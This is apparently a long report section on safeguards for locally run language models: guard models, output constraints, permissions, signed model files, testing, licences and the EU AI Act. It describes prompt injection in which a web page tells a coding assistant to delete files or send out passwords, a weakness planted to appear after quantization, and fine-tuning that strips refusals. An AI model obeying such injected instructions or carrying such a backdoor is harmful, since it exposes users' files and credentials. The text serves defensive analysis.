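SAFESHIELD did better on HarmBench, a set of 400 plainly harmful requests, where it cut the attack success rate from 15.75% to 0.25%. Removing the input check raised the rate to 6.75%, while removing the output check made no difference. HarmBench would not detect a harmful answer to an innocent question, such as a wrong dose from a health app, so this result doesn't show that a builder short on memory can skip the output check.

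The checks can reduce or increase delay. On HarmBench, the average delay fell from 2.5 seconds to 0.3 because SAFESHIELD rejected most requests before the model ran. This does not speed up ordinary requests. When the input check was removed and more requests reached the model, the average delay was 4.0 seconds with the output check and 2.4 without it. Generating several versions of each answer would also drain a phone's battery.

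Zhou and colleagues also tried recording the input check's rejections without enforcing them. The share of harmful requests that went ahead rose from 18.5% to 46%. A builder could make a similar mistake by running the guard alongside the model to save time and showing the answer before the guard finishes.

### Limiting what the model can write and do

A builder can prevent some harmful output, without having to detect it, by restricting the format of what the model returns. If a calendar app needs only a title, a date and a time, its program can force the model's output into those three fields. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and picks the next token from the rest. If the format allows only a date, the model cannot write a fake bank email, whatever the prompt.

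The compact Llama Guard is an extreme case of restricting a model's output. Its developers cut its output layer from about 128,000 tokens to 20, enough for "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few marks. This saved about 131 MB. Restricting output has little effect on products that need free text, and a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. In the calendar app, the title field could hold an insult or part of an email unless the builder also limits its length and content.

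Permissions matter most when the model can act, for instance by running commands in a code editor. Such a model may read a web page or document, written by someone other than the user, that contains hidden instructions to delete files or send out passwords. This attack is called prompt injection. A guard that checks only the user's request won't detect those instructions. Even PIGuard, a detector made for this purpose, missed some injections, catching 92.1% in tests by Waibl and colleagues.

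If the assistant can write only to the current project's folder and has no network access, an injected instruction cannot make it send out passwords, even if a guard fails to detect the instruction. The operating system can enforce such limits with almost no memory or delay. Users can usually loosen these limits, and sometimes have good reason to, since an assistant without network access cannot install a missing library.

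For actions that remain risky, the program should show the user the exact command or full email and wait for approval. If it asks about every small step, people will start approving without reading, so it should ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting a folder.

### Checking and replacing the files

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code, so a program can detect a damaged or altered model by comparing its checksum with the correct one. Checking a 2 GB file takes a few seconds.

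Such checks are useful against an attack described by Nakka and colleagues, in which someone plants a weakness that appears only after quantization, then republishes the model for others to download. A checksum on the same web page as the model offers little protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too. A digital signature is stronger. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and the product verifies the signature with a matching public key that the builder has already put in the program.

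Quantization changes the file, so the original developer's checksum and signature no longer match. The converter or product builder must sign the new file. That signature identifies the publisher but does not make the file safe, because the product will accept a signed model even if it has lost its refusals.

Signatures also protect updates, which the builder needs because its safeguards go out of date. LiteLMGuard, for example, is not trained continuously, and its developers expect it to misjudge some unfamiliar requests. If the guard is separate from the main model, the builder can correct it with a 30 MB or 440 MB download instead of a new model of nearly 2 GB. The product should also reject older signed versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. Some builders are legally required to update their products and report flaws, but builders without these duties still need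 a way to correct their mistakes.

### Testing the product that ships

Because fine-tuning and quantization can both change a model's refusals, the builder should test the final model file with the instructions and settings it will ship with, once with the guard on and once with it off. Testing with the guard off shows what protection remains if the guard fails.

Builders also need to test the compressed guard in each language they support, because English results can hide a decline in others. Compressing the 1B Llama Guard slightly lowered its wrong-flag rate in English, from 9.0% to 8.4%, but raised it from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6% to 13.5% in German.

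A product that fails on 3% of harmful prompts would still get through 100 of them without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. As a rough rule, passing n prompts without a failure rules out only failure rates above 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 prompts. Small tests also leave the rate of wrongly blocked harmless prompts uncertain. *COGNIT-Guard* reports blocking one of 238 harmless examples, or 0.42%, but with so few examples the true rate could be about 2%.

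Someone should also read the apparent failures. When Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard, they traced 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets. The builder can then keep the prompts with their corrected labels and rerun them before every update. This uses no memory on the user's device and adds no delay.

### Learning about failures without recording conversations

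If a builder has no central log, the most private way to learn about failures is a button that lets users report an answer. The program can show exactly what it will send, let users delete names or other details, and send nothing until they agree. Users can report a wrong dose or an offensive reply this way, but nobody who wanted a fake bank email will report that the model wrote it. Users may also fail to report bad advice because they don't notice it.

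Automatic records help a builder find more problems, but they also expose more private information. SAFESHIELD's log stores the text of each request along with the decision, the rule that caused it and the time taken, which helps a builder find out which check failed. On a shared computer, one family member could read in the log what another had asked about pregnancy or debt. Encrypting the log and keeping it for only a few days would reduce that risk.

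Sending the log to the builder would take away much of the privacy people chose a local model for. Even if the app sent only the blocked requests, these would likely include the most sensitive ones. In the worked example, about 50 of the 59 blocked requests would also be harmless, so a health app would be passing on private medical questions mainly because its guard had wrongly blocked them.

A builder can instead collect totals. In an old survey method called randomised response, each consenting device flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether the guard blocked anything that week, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. If p is the true share of devices with a block, then

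share reporting yes = ½p + ¼

If 30% of devices report yes, the estimated true rate is 10%. A single yes reveals little about the person, since it may be random. But with 1,000 devices the estimate is accurate only to within about six percentage points, and narrowing that to 0.6 points takes about 100,000 devices. A small company could therefore miss a rare failure. Even an accurate total would not show whether the blocks were justified, so the builder would still need some users to volunteer examples.

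### When the user can remove the safeguards

The main objection to all these measures is that whoever controls the device can remove them or download a model that already lacks refusals. SAFESHIELD, for example, keeps its rules in a configuration controlled by whoever deploys it, who on a personal laptop may be the user. A guard may therefore inconvenience mostly honest users.

In many failures, though, the person who controls the device would want the safeguard to work. A programmer does not want a web page to make the assistant delete files, and the page's author cannot change the laptop's permissions. Someone who downloads a tampered model would want the signature check to reject it. A patient has no reason to remove a warning about a dangerous dose.

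Most users probably leave the safeguards in place, although there is little direct evidence of how many remove them. Sometimes someone other than the user controls the device. A parent can lock the settings on a child's tablet, and an employer can prevent staff from changing a work laptop.

Hardware can make a safeguard harder to remove. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to run a model inside TrustZone, a protected area of Arm chips that ordinary apps cannot reach. A phone maker might protect a safeguard the same way, though this would take away some of the owner's control of the phone. The owner could still install a different model without the safeguard unless the phone maker also restricted which other programs could run.

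## What licences forbid and whether anyone can enforce them

A developer cannot stop people who have a model's weights from removing its refusals, but it can forbid this in the licence, which gives others permission to use, change and share the model. Such a rule affects a local model only if it reaches the person running the model and the developer can act against someone who ignores it.

### Two families of licence

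Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use a model for any purpose. They require anyone who redistributes the work to include the full licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). A person who uses such a model to write the fake bank email may be committing fraud but is not breaching the licence.

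Other licences, including Google's terms for earlier Gemma models, Meta's Llama licence and the OpenRAIL ("Open & Responsible AI") family, restrict what people may do with the model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found similar bans across the major developers, covering illegal activity, violence, invasion of privacy, impersonation and unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice. One OpenRAIL licence forbids using the model to give any medical advice. Such restrictions can also affect whether a model qualifies for the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act.

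Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* explicitly bans phishing, so the fake bank email would be a clear breach. It also bans attempts to get around safety filters. Read literally, that ban could cover a safety researcher testing jailbreaks as well as someone removing refusals to write scams. Product builders must also not "allow others" to break the policy, which is hard for a company to ensure when it cannot see what its users type.

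The table compares two permissive licences with Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Earlier Gemma terms | Llama 3.2 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Rules of use | None | None | Prohibited use policy | Acceptable use policy |
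| Passing the rules on | Nothing to pass on | Nothing to pass on | Required, as an enforceable term in any agreement with the recipient | Required, through a copy of the licence |
| Attribution | Licence text, existing notices and a notice on changed files | Licence text and copyright notice | Copy of the terms, a "Notice" file and a notice on changed files | Copy of the licence, a "Notice" file, "Built with Llama" and "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name |
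| Developer's right to change the rules | None for a released version | None for a released version | Google may update the use policy | None stated |
| Developer's right to end the licence | Only the patent rights, if the user brings a patent suit over the work | None stated | After a breach, and the user must then delete every copy | After a breach, and the user must then delete the model |
| Warranty | None | None | None | None |
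| Liability | Excluded as far as the law allows | Excluded | Excluded as far as the law allows | Excluded for lost profits and indirect losses |

Under all four licences, the developer promises nothing about how reliably the model will refuse harmful requests. Meta also requires licensees to cover it against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a patient sued Meta over advice from a health app built on Llama-3.2-3B, the app's maker could have to pay Meta's costs. Product liability law limits how far clauses like these can shift responsibility.

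One of Meta's rules could help users directly. The acceptable use policy for Llama 4 requires product builders to tell end users about "any known dangers" of their AI system, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts. A builder whose own tests showed that fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals would arguably have to tell its customers.

### Why Google dropped its rules for Gemma

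Google's earlier terms required anyone who shared Gemma, or a model made from it, to write the use restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient and supply a copy of Google's terms. Models made from Gemma included separate models trained on its answers to perform similarly. These terms still apply to the older models, and Google last modified them on 1 April 2026.

The next day Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. It was the first Gemma version with a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the most widely used definition of open source. Google gave three reasons:

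- autonomy, meaning that people can modify the models however they see fit;
- control, meaning that they can run the models privately on their own hardware;
- clarity, meaning that developers know their rights without having to work through "prescriptive terms of service".

Legal clarity explains Google's switch to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 better than user control does, because people could already run earlier Gemma models on their own hardware. Company lawyers know Apache 2.0 well, whereas under the earlier terms Google could change its policy after a company had built a product on the model. *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4* reports that developers had long criticised those terms as "permissive but controlled". Competition probably mattered too, since developers could avoid such terms by choosing Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini.

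Meta made a similar move four months later with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents it as a model for local use under Apache 2.0. In the blog post *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old".

A critic could say that Google lost legal leverage by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Suppose someone publishes a version of Gemma trained to write scam emails. Under the earlier terms, Google could end that person's licence, demand that they delete the model and point to the breach when asking a repository to remove it. Gemma 4's licence gives Google no such grounds. The earlier list of banned uses, which Apache 2.0 lacks, may also have made some honest companies more careful.

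Others can reply that the terms mostly burdened people who intended to obey the law anyway. A criminal willing to risk a fraud conviction is unlikely to worry about breaching Google's terms, while a company's lawyers might spend days deciding whether a tutoring product complied. This view has more evidence behind it, because restrictions often disappear as models spread and developers have rarely acted on breaches. But no one seems to have measured how many companies changed their plans because of a use policy, so the loss is hard to estimate.

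Google still restricts use in some cases. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* sets similar rules for its health models. People who use Gemma 4 through Google's servers must follow the company's general use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M's developer forum post, *GEMMA API. Important question*. That policy does not apply to people who download the same weights.

### How terms get lost along the chain

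Suppose a programmer fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B on code and uploads the result. A volunteer converts it to a 4-bit GGUF file, and a small company bundles that file with an extension for a code editor. Meta's licence gives each of them something to do:

1. The programmer must begin the new model's name with "Llama" and include the licence and the Notice file.
2. The volunteer must include both again with the converted file.
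3. The company must supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama" on its website, in the product or in its documentation.

All three must also follow the acceptable use policy. If the programmer labels the fine-tuned model "Apache 2.0" by mistake, the volunteer and the company may never learn that the policy exists.

Such relabelling is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licence labels of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they came from, and found that the label had changed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs. When the Gemma label changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's terms let people add conditions to a modified model only if they don't conflict with Google's own, so a plain Apache label would mislead anyone who relied on it. The paper suggests that developers' preference for openness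 outweighs their fear of legal action.

Volunteers who convert models often have no full licence text to pass on. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found the full text in only 4.2% of their repositories, and both the text and a copyright notice in 3.2%. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the user namton1727 pointed out that Google's repository for Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model in the same family as E2B, had the Apache label but no licence file. A missing file creates legal uncertainty, but it removes no safety rules when the licence is permissive, because permissive licences contain none.

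A developer can avoid one of these handovers by converting the model itself, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives the licence alongside the company's quantized files.

Use restrictions disappear most often when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training data set on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the model had an AI-specific licence, usually with use restrictions, the application kept that kind of licence in only 4.2% of cases and had a permissive licence in 78%. For example, the licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, restricts its use. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped the StarCoder terms.

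The researchers compared labels, and an application's label normally describes its own code, so these figures do not show that 96% of applications broke the law. A company can put its code under the MIT licence and still include Meta's licence for the model in a separate file. CrowdStrike, a security company, reproduces the Llama licence in the documentation for one of its products.

Many of the applications may not have contained a model, because the researchers looked for code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the user runs the program. Whether the maker of such an application has duties under the licence depends on the licence's wording. In *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, Mitchell (2024) marked up the changes between two versions of Meta's licence. The older version covered products that "use" Llama, and the newer one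 covers products that "contain" it. An editor extension that includes the GGUF file clearly falls under the newer wording, but one that calls a model the user has already installed through Ollama might not. Either way, a programmer using the extension may never see the use policy.

Estimates of how often licences conflict depend heavily on the rules that researchers apply. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found a conflict in 35.5% of links between a model and an application. The study assumed that an application must carry forward the use restrictions in an AI licence. The figure fell to 3.2% under the rules behind an EU licensing tool, which does not cover such restrictions, and to 1.1% under another research group's rules. Under the study's own rules, the application's maker could have resolved 86% of the conflicts by choosing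 a different licence, so many probably arose from carelessness or confusion.

All three studies by this group over-represent popular models, and the two from 2026 include only models whose makers named their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. The less popular files that volunteers upload every day could have better or worse records.

### How a developer would notice a breach

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human review that look for misuse of the company's hosted products, but no comparable monitoring exists for local models. The earlier Gemma terms give Google the right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no remote connection to a GGUF file on someone's laptop. Neither Google nor the person who receives the fake bank email can tell which model wrote it.

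A developer can detect public breaches more easily than private ones. It can search for products that contain Llama without displaying "Built with Llama", or, as Sokhansanj did, for repositories that advertise models that don't refuse requests. A licence is therefore more useful against someone who publishes an altered model than against someone who uses one privately.

Developers may also hear of harm from the press or from the person affected. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* reports that Gemma falsely linked US Senator Marsha Blackburn to criminal activity. In response, Google withdrew the model from AI Studio, its hosted tool for developers. Google could do this without relying on licence terms because it controlled the service, but it had no such control over the copies people had downloaded.

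### Who could sue

The developer is the most obvious claimant. Its two main options are to argue that someone broke a contract or that they infringed its copyright by copying its work without permission. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright also binds everyone else.

Contract law therefore works badly when a model passes from one person to another. The programmer who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website has probably made a contract with Meta, but someone who installs the editor extension may never have heard of the licence. Under Meta's licence, any use of the model counts as acceptance, and Google's terms apply wherever a person obtained Gemma, but a court might not accept that a person agreed to terms they never saw. Henderson and Lemley expect that the developer will often have no valid contract with the person it wants to sue.

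Google tried to close this gap by requiring redistributors to include the restrictions in their own agreements. A volunteer who does so may be able to sue someone who downloads the file and misuses it, but is unlikely to have the money or motive to sue. If the volunteer leaves the restrictions out, Google may have a claim against the volunteer but none against the person who did the harm.

Even if a licence is a valid contract, enforcing it in court may achieve little. Contract damages usually compensate the claimant's own losses, and Google loses almost nothing when someone uses Gemma to cheat a bank's customers. A court order to stop would be more useful, if Google could identify the person. The cheated customers are not parties to the licence, so they would normally have to rely on the law against fraud.

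Another obstacle in the United States is preemption, which means that federal copyright law can override state contract law when a contract would create rights that resemble copyright. Courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far this goes. According to Henderson and Lemley, preemption particularly threatens terms that forbid copying something copyright does not protect.

Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California law to sue the operators of websites that created intimate pictures of people without their consent, using altered open image models. Licences for such models almost universally forbade this use, yet Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuit by a developer against the people responsible.

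### Whether copyright protects weights

If copyright protected a model's weights, a developer could take legal action against people who never agreed to its licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open-source software licence can be conditions on the permission to copy. Someone who copies the software without meeting those conditions infringes the copyright, even without a contract.

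Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also excludes purely functional things, and weights only determine how a computer turns an input into an output. A developer could reply that its staff made creative choices when they selected the training data, as the editor of an anthology does. Henderson and Lemley consider that argument weak, though they present their conclusion as only probable.

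Winning that argument would not make every rule enforceable through copyright. US courts distinguish conditions on the right to copy from separate promises, which only contract law can enforce. A ban on phishing is much less closely connected to copying than a requirement to include the licence with each copy, so the rules most relevant to safety could be the hardest to enforce through copyright.

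Developers may have a better chance in the EU, where a separate right protects substantial investment in a database, even if making it took no creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. It leaves open whether a fine-tuned model would also qualify for copyright as a work derived from the original.

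The law firm Reed Smith reports in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* that in July 2026 a Munich court found infringing copies of musical works inside a model that had memorised them. The ruling protects the owners of the music, but it does not establish that the model's developer owns the weights.

Doubts about whether copyright covers model weights weaken permissive licences too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues warn that people who redistribute a model without its licence text may be infringing copyright. But if no copyright exists in the weights, redistributing them does not infringe the developer's copyright, and the developer would struggle to enforce even the duty to credit it. This matters less for misuse than the loss of use restrictions, but it means moving to Apache 2.0 does not remove all the legal uncertainty Google hoped to avoid.

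### What developers have done so far

Courts enforce licences for ordinary software. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeal court ordered a telecoms company to pay substantial damages for breaching an open-source licence. The case concerned code written by people, which copyright clearly protects, and the owner had a commercial reason to sue.

In the best-known attempt to control the spread of a language model, Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. US law lets copyright owners use such notices to have infringing material removed without going to court. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

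As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. In most of the prominent AI copyright cases since then, owners of training material have instead sued developers. In one, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026.

Henderson and Lemley think developers have held back from suing more because their legal case is weak than because of the cost. Some of these developers are among the world's richest companies, so cost alone does not explain why they haven't sued. A developer that sued and lost would also show everyone else that they could ignore its licence.

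Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly and that developers should rely more on technical safeguards. They partly welcome the fact that licence terms are hard to enforce, because companies also use the terms to restrict competitors, and the terms can discourage legitimate research. But they accept that developers lose one of their few ways to prevent misuse.

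A law can also require developers to include particular terms in their licences and act on violations. California's AI Transparency Act obliges certain companies to require that licensees keep a system's ability to label AI-generated content. If such a company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The company can comply by sending a notice, even if the licensee keeps running the altered model.

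## What the EU AI Act requires of each actor

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies whatever their licences say. The developer of a three-billion-parameter model must publish a summary of its training data, but does not have to show that the model declines harmful requests. A company that builds the same model into a recruitment tool will have to test the whole product, keep records and report serious failures.

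### Models, systems and roles

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained component, such as the weights of Llama-3.2-3B. An AI system is something people can use, such as a chat app that combines a model with an interface, standing instructions and perhaps a filter. The rules for models cover only general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The rules for systems depend mainly on what the system is for.

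A provider places a model or system on the EU market under its own name, whether for a charge or for free. A deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a model's provider. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

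Under these guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a repository remains the provider, even if it is based in the United States or China. It can avoid that role by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If a product builder puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the builder becomes the model's provider.

The table applies these definitions to the chain of actors around a local model.

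| Actor | Usual role under the Act | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model, if the model is general-purpose | Building the model into its own product makes it provider of the system too |
| Converter | None | Very extensive further training |
| Repository | None for models that others upload | Publishing a model of its own |
| Maker of the software that runs the model | Unclear, and probably provider of a system if it supplies a finished chat program with a model | Releasing the program as open source can remove most duties |
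| Product builder | Provider of the system | A high-risk purpose adds many duties |
| Deploying organisation | Deployer | Turning the product to a high-risk use makes it a provider |
| User | None for purely personal use | Professional use makes the person a deployer |

Google supplies both Gemini Nano and the Chrome features that use it, so it is both a model provider and a system provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the model. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model usually answers to a national authority instead.

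The amendments also postponed several deadlines:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for systems, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
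| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems with a high-risk use, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### When a small model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines general-purpose models by what they can do, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rough test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or make images or video from text.

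For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making the prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four.

The model card in Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* gives 1.23 billion parameters for the smaller text model and 3.21 billion for the larger, with up to nine trillion training tokens:

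- Llama-3.2-1B: 6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10^22
- Llama-3.2-3B: 6 × 3.21 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^23

The smaller model falls below the threshold and the larger one above it. The Commission did the same calculation for several widely used models without naming them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 | No |
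| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's Model D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's Model F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters, but only Model C is above the threshold, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Developers often train small models for a long time to make up for their size, so many models that fit easily on a phone count as general-purpose.

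The result can also depend on the method. Instead of counting tokens, a developer may multiply the time its processors ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reports 370,000 processor-hours for Llama-3.2-1B. With the Commission's assumption that processors run at half their top speed, that gives

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23

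This is ten times the first estimate and well above the threshold. The Commission's list includes an unnamed model with about one billion parameters and the same number of hours on the same kind of chip, so the Commission has probably classed Llama-3.2-1B as above the threshold. The two estimates would agree if the processors had run at 5% of their top speed. The hours may also include work that the formula leaves out. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, so Meta would need its internal records to settle the matter.

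The compute behind the small Llama models is hard to count, partly because Meta did not train them from scratch. It used pruning, which cuts parts out of a larger trained model, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions. For distillation, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. It does count the compute behind reused weights, which seems to cover pruning, but it states this rule when explaining how to measure the very largest models. It is unclear whether the rule also applies at 10^23 floating-point operations.

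Suppose a developer trains a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then prunes it. The original training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. If those operations count toward the pruned model, it would be above the threshold however small it is. The Commission also treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation and quantization as examples of how such work blurs the boundaries. A pruned version might therefore have the same status as the larger model without any new calculation.

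Gemma 4 E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total but only 2.3 billion effective ones. The Commission's formula uses the total, which would put the model above the compute threshold after about 3.3 trillion training tokens. With the effective count, it would take about 7.2 trillion. The formula is meant for models that use all their parameters on every token, so using the total probably overstates the compute needed to train E2B's large lookup tables.

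The compute test has exceptions in both directions. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A model that only completes lines of code, like those JetBrains ships, would probably qualify. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do many different tasks. Llama-3.2-1B can chat, summarise and rewrite text in several languages, so Meta would be taking a risk by relying on the lower estimate.

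### What the developer must do

The provider of a general-purpose model has five main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Give product builders the information they need to understand and integrate the model.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

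None of these duties sets a minimum standard for refusing harmful requests. A developer could report that its model answers half of all jailbreak prompts and still meet every duty on the list.

Duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Llama-3.2-3B would have to be trained on about 520 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. These duties, like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before release, therefore target dangers that small models seldom pose.

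### The open-source exemption

Developers of open models can escape three of the five duties: the documentation for authorities, the information for product builders and the EU representative. The European Commission sets these conditions:

- the licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model;
- the developer does not charge for any of this, directly or indirectly;
- the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public;
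- the model does not pose systemic risk.

Developers who publish their model's weights must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights don't show what text the developers used or whether they respected copyright owners' wishes.

Gemma 4 E2B, with its Apache 2.0 licence, should easily meet the licence condition. Llama 3.2 probably fails it, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the European Commission lists limits based on user numbers among the terms that disqualify a licence. Meta also asks people to share contact information before they download the model from Hugging Face. The Commission treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as a form of payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

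A licence that bans harmful uses can still qualify. The Commission accepts specific safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk and do not unfairly single out groups of users. A ban on phishing, like the one in Google's earlier Gemma terms, might well be accepted. The OpenRAIL licence that forbids all medical advice would be harder to defend, since it also rules out harmless questions about a cold.

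Under the exemption, product builders lose their right to documentation from the developer. The loss is limited, because the developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical instructions for integrating it. But a builder that wants to know how often the model refuses harmful requests may have to run its own tests.

The deadline for compliance also depends on when a model was released. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 and had to comply from the start. The Commission can now fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to recall a model from the market, but this would not remove the copies already on people's laptops.

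### Why fine-tuning rarely makes anyone a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission expects this only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

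For Llama-3.2-3B, a third of the original compute is about 5.8 × 10^22 operations. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on ten million tokens, roughly 20,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each:

6 × 3.21 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^17 operations

This is about 1/300,000 of the threshold. The company would have to train on about three trillion tokens to cross it. If the company could not find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission would instead use a threshold of a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, which is still far more than the company would use.

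Quantization uses very little compute too. Making one of Meta's 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B took 1.7 processor-hours, compared with 370,000 for the original training. Another version, which Meta trained further to reduce the effect of the rounding, took 1,300 processor-hours, or about 0.35% of the original training. A converter that published either version would not become a provider.

Yet modifications on this scale can greatly change how often a model refuses harmful requests, as the fine-tuning experiments with a few thousand examples showed. The number of operations roughly indicates how much new material a model has learned, but a model can stop refusing after learning very little. The Commission's broader test may not capture these modifications either, because a model that no longer refuses arguably has the same capabilities as before.

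A high threshold is reasonable because many people who publish modified models probably could not run a compliance programme. The Commission wanted a test that small actors could easily apply, and it made the threshold relative so as not to disadvantage people who modify small models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and expects the number to grow.

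Lowering the threshold would also have a limited effect on safety. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used, and apply a copyright policy to that data. It would not have to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests unless the EU added that duty.

### What an ordinary product must do

Most products that run a local model are not high-risk under the Act, so their builders have few duties. These builders must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, avoid the banned practices and follow the transparency rules. A builder can ship a homework app with no guard model and no safety tests without breaching these duties, provided the app does nothing that the Act bans or classes as high-risk.

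The main transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is presumably obvious to programmers who see suggestions in grey text, but it may not be to visitors to a website that uses Gemini Nano to answer questions. The site owner is probably the provider of that system, so the owner should tell them.

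The Commission issued final guidelines on these rules in July 2026. According to the law firm summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The builder of an agent that might contact people must design it to disclose this by default. A local assistant that sends emails for its owner would have to tell recipients that an AI wrote the message and on whose behalf.

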